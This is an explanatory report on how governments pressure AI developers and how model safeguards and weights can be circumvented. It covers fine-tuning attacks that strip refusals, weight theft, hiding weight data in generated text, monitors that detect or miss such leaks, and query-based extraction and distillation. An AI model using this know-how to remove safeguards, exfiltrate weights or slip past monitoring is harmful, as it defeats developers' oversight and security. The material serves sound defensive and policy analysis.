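On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy directing the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Rozenshtein reports that the department had 180 days to do so. The instruction was addressed to the department's own officials, so a developer could still refuse the clause and lose the business.

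A developer that accepts the clause gives up its contractual right to object to any lawful use. The clause doesn't give the department the weights or a right to the next version, and the model may still refuse a lawful request because of its training. The developer could still object to an unlawful use, but on a closed network it would be no better able to detect one than before.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, considered similar language. On March 6, a week after Trump's ban, it issued a draft clause for its contracts for AI capabilities, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have let the government use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for as long as the contract lasted. It would also have taken precedence over the seller's own licence terms,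 according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

GSA pulled back from the sweeping licence in a revised clause on June 17, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revised clause lets contractors keep trade secrets out of the documents they must provide. It also requires the government to give written notice and a chance to fix a breach before ending a contract for cause.

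The revision focuses on government data in large language models. In *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), Venable still expects it to impose substantial obligations if GSA finalises it. It remained a proposal on July 20, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

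Both versions put the obligations on the prime contractor, the company that deals directly with GSA. This is often a reseller, not the developer. To win a sale, a reseller could promise an agency more than the developer's licence allows. The promise wouldn't bind the developer, but the developer might not hear about it until the agency asked for something the developer had refused to sell.

### Pressure without an order

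The government doesn't need to win any of these legal arguments if the developer gives in first. Baker writes that a possible power is sometimes "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation without invoking the law". The supply chain laws, for example, let the department exclude a supplier but not order it to accept new terms. The prospect of exclusion could still have made Anthropic accept them.

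According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat by the deadline and chosen the designation and the ban instead. The threats were hard to reconcile, since using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national defence, while the designation treated it as a danger. Judge Lin counted this against the government. But the contradiction would hardly have reassured a company deciding whether to sign, because either threat could badly hurt it.

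Anthropic refused anyway. It is harder to tell whether pressure worked on its competitors. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported on February 19 that three other leading labs were negotiating with the department and debating the terms internally. Within a week, Rozenshtein wrote that other companies had reportedly accepted the department's terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had accepted them for classified work too. These companies may have feared exclusion, or may have had no objection and wanted the business. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns.

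Judge Lin's final ruling against retaliation somewhat limits the government's power to pressure companies, but it came six months after the ban, and the Washington appeals court later rejected the same constitutional argument. A company that signed in February couldn't have counted on a court to protect it if it had refused.

A developer always knows when someone has threatened it, but the public might not, because a company that gives in quietly has little reason to disclose the threat.

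### Secret orders and orders to someone else

A company that has to obey a secret order usually knows about it, even if the public doesn't. The government can classify the details of a military contract, but the company's cleared staff still have to know what to deliver. An FBI national security letter can require a company to hand over certain customer records and forbid it to reveal that it received the letter. Such a letter might require a developer to identify some of its users, but it wouldn't let the FBI use the model.

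The government could in principle address a priority or allocation order to Amazon instead of Anthropic, since Amazon runs most Claude models in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter. The Defense Production Act generally protects a company from damages for complying with an order, so Amazon might not owe Anthropic anything for breaking their agreement. If the order or the contract behind it were classified, Amazon might not be free to explain the breach. Anthropic could perhaps notice unexpected usage in its accounts with Amazon, but not identify who was responsible. There is no public evidence that the government has tried this, and the dispute over what counts as an existing product would apply to Amazon too.

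China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and to keep what they know of it secret. Its wording is so broad that a Chinese developer could hardly refuse a demand by arguing that it doesn't sell the product in question. The developer would know about the demand, but it couldn't lawfully publish its refusal the way Anthropic did in February.

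## What can a customer change by fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on new examples. A customer that can do this itself doesn't need the developer's engineers, whereas a government that ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude would depend on Anthropic's engineers to do the work well. Customers routinely fine-tune models for particular jobs; a hospital, for example, might train one to write discharge letters in its house format. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's trained refusals, sometimes unintentionally.

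### The low-rank method

The customer collects prompts along with the answers it wants, and a program makes small changes to the weights until the model is more likely to give such answers. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of hardware. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts the memory needed to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 with 175 billion weights, at 1.2 terabytes. The paper's method, low-rank adaptation, reduced that to 350 gigabytes.

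Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. The low-rank method leaves such a matrix, W, as it is and adds a correction:

new matrix = W + BA

B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and training changes only these two. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. (The number 16 is the rank.)

Numbers in W: 8,192 × 8,192 ≈ 67.1 million

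Numbers in B and A: 8,192 × 16 + 16 × 8,192 = 262,144

Share: 262,144 / 67.1 million ≈ 0.4%

Multiplying B by A gives a full-size matrix, so the correction can alter every number in W. But it can change the output in only 16 independent directions, compared with 8,192 for an unrestricted correction. The method assumes that a new task needs only a simple change, however complicated the model is. That assumption seems to hold, since Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, and their method did about as well as full fine-tuning on several models.

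The small matrices make up an adapter. In one set-up for GPT-3, with rank 4 and corrections to only some of the matrices, the adapter took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model. A customer can keep a separate adapter for each office and swap them on a single copy of the model. The customer can also add BA to W permanently, which makes the merged model no larger or slower than the original. An adapter does nothing without the model it was trained for. But someone who already has the weights can make a private variant cheaply and store it easily, and the original model's developer may or may not be able to recognise it later.

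### Who can watch the training?

How much a developer learns about fine-tuning depends on whose machines do the training.

| | Developer's service | Cloud provider | Weights in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can screen the training examples? | The developer | The provider; the developer only if the contract allows it | Only the customer |
| Who can test the result? | The developer and the customer | The provider and the customer | Only the customer |
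| Who can filter later requests? | The developer | The provider | Only the customer |
| Can the customer move the altered model elsewhere? | Ordinarily not | Ordinarily not | Yes |

A customer who fine-tunes a model on the developer's own service must upload the training examples, so the developer can scan them before training starts. The developer can reject the job if the examples show a model answering requests it should refuse. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock screened fine-tuning for harmful content, while Google's Vertex AI did not. The providers may have changed their practices since.

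Screening can't catch everything, because harmless-looking data can have harmful effects. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers mixed a small share of harmful examples into ordinary ones, or wrote examples that didn't trigger the filters on commercial services. Fine-tuning on entirely innocent data can also make a customer's model refuse less.

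The developer can also test the fine-tuned model. It might put the same few hundred forbidden requests to the model before and after training. If the model refused 95% of them before and only 60% after, the developer could withhold the new version, even if the training data looked harmless. This test would miss a change that appears only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. But the model still runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can score every later request with classifiers, and a sudden run of forbidden requests would show up in the scores.

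When a cloud provider runs the fine-tuning, it can screen the training data and test the resulting model, but the developer may be unable to do either. Anthropic cannot enter the accounts in which Amazon runs most Claude models, so it would depend on Amazon to make these checks for a fine-tuned version. A provider that checks only for the worst content could miss a change that matters a great deal to the developer.

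A customer with the weights can train them on its own machines without uploading the examples, getting the result approved or sending later requests outside its network. Hossain and colleagues note that some defences change the fine-tuning itself, such as by adding safety examples, and others repair the model afterwards. Both require central control of the training, which nobody has once the weights are elsewhere, so the developer can only prepare the model in advance.

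Having a model on a closed network doesn't necessarily give a customer access to its weights. An officer who types prompts into Claude Gov can't fine-tune it, because fine-tuning requires access to the weight files and suitable training software. Engineers at the contractor or cloud host are more likely to have both. There is no public evidence that anyone fine-tuned Claude Gov without Anthropic.

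### How easily do refusals disappear?

By 2023, researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples could remove many of its refusals, and that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken them too. Developers and academics have since proposed dozens of defences. Many withstood thousands or even tens of thousands of training steps in their inventors' own tests (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). When other researchers attacked the defended models, even the best defences lasted only several hundred steps.

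Hossain and colleagues tried to settle the matter by running the same test on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with at most 8 billion weights. They tampered with the models in nine ways, including ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. For each model and attack, they ran 40 trials to find the settings that did the most damage. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

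A high harmfulness score alone wouldn't mean much, because a badly damaged model may agree to every request without being able to answer it correctly. One Qwen model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers optimized only for harmfulness. They therefore counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on that test.

Even with this limit, all 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Nothing in the results suggests that size alone protects a model. In a smaller set of trials, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, while the 8-billion-weight version scored 0.83 under the same attack. The newest commercial models may be much larger and have had more safety training, so these figures don't directly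 apply to them.

The defences mostly failed. The researchers applied seven, each to three models. Four changed the average score under deliberate attack by no more than 0.04 on two of the three models. In one published model, a defence called TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12. But that model got only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended version, so few customers would want it, whether or not it had been tampered with.

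The defences did better against a weak attack, limited to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. With careful tuning, one defence cut a Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. So a defence may still protect against careless fine-tuning or an amateur who gives up early, but it would be much less useful against a government that can pay engineers to keep trying.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, because fine-tuning can uncover knowledge that a refusal only hides. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main training set, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used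 for training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier defences withstood. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information if a prompt or a search tool supplies it. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information supplied in this way.

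Filtering suits topics that most users don't need. It wouldn't have enforced Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans, because analysts need the same skills, such as summarising messages and linking names across records, for permitted work. The developer also has to choose the forbidden topics before the expensive part of training begins, and no one can add the filter to a model a customer already holds.

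Fine-tuning does little for a customer like the Pentagon, whose main obstacle was a contract term. It would help much more at an agency whose requests were repeatedly refused, as the public health agency's were.

### What fine-tuning doesn't supply

Fine-tuning is better at changing how a model uses its abilities than at giving it new ones. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around capabilities the model already has. Their own experiment supports this: the 300 million tokens of extra text, roughly 1/1,800 of the models' original training data, weren't enough to make up for what the filter had removed. An army could use fine-tuning to teach a model its abbreviations and report formats. But if the model can't plan a supply route at all, a few thousand good examples of supply plans will probably teach it only to write plans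 that look right.

A customer could keep training on far more data, but at some point this becomes a large part of the work of building a model and requires the chips and specialists for that work.

Fine-tuning also doesn't give the customer access to the developer's later versions. An adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights. When Anthropic trains a new Claude, its weight matrices have different values and may have different shapes, so the old adapter won't fit or won't have the intended effect. The customer can reuse its training examples to fine-tune the new model, but only after getting the new weights, which the developer can withhold.

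Reliability may be the most serious gap. Amodei objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare on the grounds that it would make mistakes, and a model that has stopped refusing makes just as many. It may make more, since tampering often reduces general ability somewhat. The developer's test results also no longer apply, because they are for the original model. The Pentagon could test an altered model as it tests new ones, but someone would have to build tests for the new use, including the rare situations where a mistake does the most harm.

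### The Pentagon's "military-tuned" models

In September 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the first deployments of "military-tuned frontier AI models". The evidence suggests that the developers took part, although the phrase could be read to mean that the Pentagon had retrained commercial models on its own.

These models run on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work. Google's Gemini had been there since December, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined it at the end of August. OpenAI had announced its part in February, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that work on a version for sensitive unclassified information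 began that month. The Department of War described the launch as part of a partnership with OpenAI dating from 2025.

It is less clear what "tuned" means here. The department called ChatGPT Mil "tailored to warfighter needs", but the features it listed were chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a repeated task). A developer can offer all of these without changing the model's weights. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes Grok similarly, listing several reasoning modes and customisable workspaces. The developers may also have fine-tuned the models, but the published descriptions don't establish that.

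Some refusals probably did change, at least in Google's and xAI's products. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported in February that both companies had removed some restrictions from the models themselves, while OpenAI was offering the Pentagon the same ChatGPT that everyone else used, with its standard guardrails. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's deal lifted many of the usual restrictions and kept some safeguards. The two accounts are compatible if the lifted restrictions were mostly contract terms. ChatGPT Mil didn't launch until six months later, so OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime.

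The models on GenAI.mil are poor evidence of what the military uses in combat. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI intends them for combat, and that the Pentagon is developing separate tools for classified networks.

There is better evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that refuses less. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, released through a lawsuit, that lists work on "OpenAI Mission Models" and defines them as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording, which the Pentagon had proposed in a draft. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with the company.

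The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it wasn't the final one. A version dated February 27 has the same heading about refining Mission Models, but the government has blacked out the text below it. We can reasonably conclude that the department asked for such a model, but we don't know whether OpenAI built one.

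The department made its request to the developer. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found in the same set of records that the department's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all provided for the "iterative refinement" of their models. According to the February document, OpenAI also places its own engineers with the military. A developer that helps in this way can learn a lot about the intended use, even if it never sees the prompts.

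The department has discussed going further, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. It would bring copies of commercial models into secure data centres and have the companies train them there on secret material, such as surveillance reports. The department would own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a security clearance. OpenAI might then supply the model and the training method without being able to read most of the examples or test the result on real work. The trained copy would also contain secrets, which would give the government a strong reason never to let it leave the secure data centres. Public descriptions of the plan do not specify who would own the new weights.

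The department chose to replace Claude rather than alter it. Michael said in September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models, and that soldiers who used the newer ChatGPT liked it a lot better. He said this during a lawsuit, which gave him a strong incentive to make these claims. Still, an agency has little need to fine-tune a model whose developer is reluctant if it can buy one from a willing competitor.

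### Open-weight models as a substitute

A government that no leading company will supply can still download an open-weight model, often lawfully. That model's developer has not refused it access, so it doesn't need a false name, a reseller or a legal order. Once it has the weights, it can fine-tune them, remove refusals and run the resulting model on a closed network.

The US military is interested in open models even though it has other suppliers, partly because it can inspect them and modify them to suit a particular job. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that the military's agreements for classified networks cover Nvidia's open Nemotron models. They also include Reflection AI, a start-up that was working on open systems but hadn't yet released a model.

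An open model usually comes with a licence. Apache 2.0, a common one, doesn't restrict what a user does with the model, but Meta's terms for its Llama models forbade military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted a Llama model for military questions. Meta said this use was unauthorised. Days later, it made an exception to its ban for US national security agencies and their contractors.

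Meta could do very little about the Chinese model beyond objecting. It had no account to close or server to switch off, and a lawsuit against a foreign army would probably have failed. Copyright may not protect weights, so a developer may have to rely on the licence as a contract, which someone who got the file from a third party might never have accepted. The case became public because the researchers had published papers on their work. A military that wanted to keep its use secret could choose not to publish, and the running model would send no data back to Meta.

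A licence, like a usage policy, may have more effect on a large company with lawyers than on other users. The developer can also publish its next model on stricter terms, or not at all, but it can't recall the copies that people already have.

The main drawback of substituting an open model is that open models are somewhat behind closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues put the usual gap at six to twelve months in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated it at about four months in May 2026. Both figures are averages, and the gap may be wider for the particular job a government needs done. It may also be wider for a government that won't use Chinese models, since Chinese companies publish many of the open ones.

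A gap this short also makes a frozen copy of a closed model less valuable. Suppose an agency keeps running Claude after Anthropic has stopped supplying new versions. If open models stay four months behind the best closed ones, they will match the agency's copy in about four months, and after that the agency would do better to download a new open model. It might still keep Claude for a while, because Anthropic had adapted it to classified material and the agency had built its other software around it.

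## Can the model be copied by theft or imitation?

An open-weight model doesn't help someone who wants Claude itself, or any other closed model that is still ahead of the open ones. If the developer won't supply the model, that person may try to copy it. "Stealing a model" can mean any of three things, with very different results: taking the file of weights, working out some of the weights from the model's answers, or training another model on those answers until it behaves similarly (distillation).

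| | Stolen weights | Part recovered through queries | Distilled imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the copier get? | The whole model | One layer and a few facts about the design | A different model that gives similar answers |
| How close is it? | Identical | Nearly exact for that layer, which can't answer anything alone | Closest on the kinds of request it was trained on |
| What does it take? | Access to the file | Hosted access that reveals detailed scores | A great deal of hosted access |
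| Where might the developer notice? | Access logs and outgoing data | Unusual requests | Networks of accounts with repetitive prompts |

### Leaks since 2023

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two. The weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared with selected researchers, appeared online in March 2023. In January 2024, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a model circulating as "Miqu" was the company's, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, the weights apparently came from people who had received them legitimately, rather than from a break-in at the developer.

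The nearest confirmed case since then involves an intermediary, Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open models for other businesses. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, describes two break-ins at the company in October 2026. On October 6 Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials, and it initially told customers it had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets. On October 24 attackers got into its development machines through a security failure at an outside cloud provider. In November the company acknowledged that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights.

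UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that hackers accessed partly built models during the first break-in. If that is right, Fireworks took about a month to correct its first assurance.

This was not the theft of a leading closed model. The weights were incomplete, and "access" doesn't establish that anyone copied them out. Fireworks thinks the attackers wanted money, perhaps from reselling access to language models, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*. But the attackers reached customers' weights through a supplier's supplier, which those customers may never have thought about. Cursor, one of those customers, then had an intrusion too. The Russian business site Инк reports that this intrusion began with an access key Cursor had given Fireworks.

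Reports of a "leaked model" can also refer to a leak of documents about the model, which is much less serious. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes how a misconfigured publishing system exposed nearly 3,000 internal Anthropic documents in March, including draft announcements of Mythos. The article doesn't mention weights.

The few known cases don't show how often states succeed. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Such attackers usually stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them.

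### What would stop a state?

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords and bribing employees to staging an armed break-in. It divided attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and matched each class with the level of security that should stop it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
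|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, up-to-date software |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | A limit on outgoing data enforced by hardware, four independent layers |
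| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything the lower ones require. In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve, because it did not think standard products and practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Level 5 would keep weights off any outside network except while the model is serving users, and would prevent even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. Some of the necessary equipment still had to be developed. A company would probably also need help from the national security agencies, which would be awkward to seek if it had just refused its own government something.

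The number of layers matters because an attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose each layer has a 20% chance of failing, independently of the others.

Two layers: 0.2² = 4%

Four layers: 0.2⁴ = 0.16%

Eight layers: 0.2⁸ ≈ 0.0003%

An employee with the keys to several security layers breaks the assumption that the layers fail independently. The experts agreed that insiders were a serious risk but disagreed about what to do. Some insisted that weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to, say, the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The experts disagreed even more about defending against states. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

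The less capable classes of attacker have probably become more dangerous since 2024. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI available in April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Defences designed to stop amateurs may now have to withstand much better tools.

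Several developers have policies that promise stronger security as their models become more capable. In 2024 RAND noted that these policies did not yet include concrete plans for the security measures. Outsiders can't easily judge which security level a company has reached, since a sensible company won't publish its weak points and specialists disagree about how to assess them.

Level 5 seems to be some years away. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls meant to achieve it by 2028 or 2029, and begins with buildings, hardware and staff because these have to be planned years ahead. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach that level. For now, a developer should probably assume that a leading state could take its weights if it made this a top priority.

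### Moving a terabyte

The size of the file gives the developer some protection. Take a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each.

Size: 1 trillion bytes = 1 terabyte = 8 trillion bits

Time at 1 gigabit a second: 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

Time at 10 gigabytes a day: 100 days

At a gigabit a second, a speed that many offices have, a theft could begin and end in one night. At 10 gigabytes a day, the security team has more than three months to notice. (A thief who accepts a slightly worse copy can store each weight in fewer bits, so the file may be smaller.)

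A limit on outgoing data therefore slows the theft of a model's weights. RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit at level 4, because an intruder who controls a server can change its software. The limit also has to apply to all the servers together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For the terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which takes less than a second to send at a gigabit a second. If each server had its own allowance of 10 gigabytes a day, the attacker would use 1% of each allowance.

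A strict limit on outgoing data is easy to set on a machine that only stores weights, but harder on a public service. A 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day allows about 3.3 million answers, far fewer than a popular service sends. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate users, while others thought they would severely harm legitimate use without stopping thieves.

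The developer can also monitor access to the file. At level 2, it tracks every copy on its network and logs sensitive access. At level 3, employees can use the weights only through software designed to prevent copying. An attempt to read the whole file then stands out, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to do so. An intruder may try to edit the logs, so level 4 protects them in hardware. None of this helps if someone has left another copy on a less secure server.

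### Weights hidden in answers

An intruder who controls a server could hide pieces of a model's weights in its answers, which have to leave the data centre. At many points in an answer, several next tokens are about equally plausible, so the intruder can encode a little information by choosing between them. The text still reads normally, so a filter that looks for strange text can miss the hidden data.

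Rinberg and colleagues propose checking which tokens the server picks. A server normally picks tokens partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens. If it doesn't, the original server may have tampered with the answer. The check takes relatively little computation because the trusted server can process the full answer at once instead of writing it token by token.

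Even uncompromised servers sometimes produce different outputs for the same request, because tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues estimated how much variation is normal and treated anything beyond it as suspicious. On a model with 30 billion weights, this reduced the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. By their estimate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through a service's daily traffic would then take over 200 days instead of about one.

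That delay could defeat the purpose of the theft, because open models might have caught up with the stolen one by then.

A patient attacker can still leave too little evidence in any one token to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore combine evidence from many answers. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each answer:

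new score = old score × (1 + λ(A − q))

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch, meaning a different token where the two leading candidates weren't close, and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ sets how strongly each answer counts.

Suppose q is 5% and λ is 4. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 4.8, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. If only one answer in 20 is suspicious, the score tends to shrink. If half of them are, eight answers are enough to bring it above 200:

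4.8⁴ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 217

The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. An honest server's score does not grow on average, so it is unlikely to reach that threshold. With the settings Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. This guarantee holds only while prompts and software stay similar to those used to estimate q. The real monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "close", and adjusts λ as it runs.

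The researchers tested the monitor on four open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every simulated attack, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. A simpler rule, based on the classifier from Rinberg and colleagues, raised an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. That rule missed all of these attacks and flagged all the honest traffic.

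An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can limit their changes to tokens that were nearly tied. On one model, the monitor still caught every attack that leaked about 0.026 bits per token. On another model, whose honest answers varied more, it never caught a leak of about 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers. Checking more answers might reveal the leak, but not if the rate of suspicious answers stays within the monitor's normal range.

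Even an undetected leak at this rate is slow:

8 trillion bits / 0.03 bits per token ≈ 270 trillion tokens

A compromised service that produced a trillion tokens a day would need about nine months to leak the whole model. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, so the method protects weights much better than it protects small secrets.

Keri Warr, a researcher at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers, so the company is probably interested in such checks, but that doesn't mean it uses them. The method covers only one way of stealing a model and needs a second server that the intruder doesn't control.

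### What a thief still needs

A thief needs computers to run the stolen weights. If each chip has 100 gigabytes of memory, the terabyte model needs at least ten chips for the weights alone, plus memory for requests in progress. A small company could afford that for a few users, but a ministry with tens of thousands of staff would need many sets of chips. NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. If the developer discovered which data centre was running the model, it could ask the owner to take it down. A state could avoid this by using its own data centres.

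Using the model costs far less than training it. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

The thief also has to know the model's architecture, which determines how its matrices fit together. Many of the developer's employees know it, a description of it takes up little space, and RAND thinks an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights. The thief then needs engineers to write or adapt software that runs the model at a useful speed.

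The developer won't give a thief updates or support. To build the next model, the thief would need the know-how behind the stolen one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that this know-how is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's expertise. It would be hard to steal all of it, but a brief conversation can give away a single idea.

### What queries can recover

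Someone without the model's file can still work out a little of what is in it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, through ordinary paid access for less than $20.

A language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h. Its last layer is a matrix, W, that turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

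scores = W × h

Suppose h has 1,024 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The model produces 50,000 scores, but they can vary in at most 1,024 independent ways because they all depend on h. With enough information about the scores, a researcher can find the length of h by counting those independent ways. The researcher can also recover W "up to symmetries", meaning a version of W that gives the same scores but may describe h in different coordinates.

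Carlini and colleagues used this method to find that h has 1,024 numbers in Ada and 2,048 in Babbage. They also found the exact length of h in GPT-3.5 Turbo, another OpenAI model, and estimated that recovering that model's last layer would cost less than $2,000.

The last layer is a very small part of a large model. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, and its last layer converts a vector h of 10,000 numbers into a score for each of the 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary. That layer has about a billion weights, or 0.1% of the total.

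Weights in the last layer: 100,000 × 10,000 = 1 billion

Share of the model: 0.1%

This method doesn't recover the other 99.9% of the weights, which determine h. A competitor might learn something about the model's design, but a government that wanted to use the model would gain nothing useful. The results are more than two years old, and a provider can make such an attack harder by revealing less about the scores.

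### What an imitation can learn

In distillation, the model being imitated is the teacher and the new model is the student. If the trainer can see the teacher's probabilities, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the teacher gives to token i, and qᵢ is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two match. Suppose the teacher gives "doctor" 60%, "physician" 35% and all other words combined 5%. The student can learn from this one example that "doctor" and "physician" are both good choices. If the trainer sees only that the teacher wrote "doctor", the student needs more examples to learn the same thing. Customers with hosted access often see only the text, which makes imitation less efficient.

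A student can also copy its teacher more closely when the task is narrow. In *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), researchers imitated embedding models sold by OpenAI and Cohere. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, which a search engine can compare with the numbers for other texts. The students, which started from BERT, an older open model, mimicked their teachers accurately and were cheap to train. This is an unusually easy case for distillation, because the service gives customers the teacher's complete output and the student has only one job to learn.

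A general chat model is much harder to imitate. The 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba would total about 29 billion tokens if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. O'Brien and colleagues used about 550 billion tokens just to train models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. So the exchanges couldn't have replaced the imitating model's basic training, but they could have improved a model that was already fairly good, especially at the tasks they covered.

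Measuring the improvement requires giving the same test to the teacher and to the student before and after distillation. If the student's score rose from 50 to 65 and the teacher scored 80, distillation would have closed half the gap. It might have closed almost none of the gap on a subject that the exchanges didn't cover. Neither result can be worked out from the number of exchanges, or from the student's final score alone, since that doesn't show how good the student was before.

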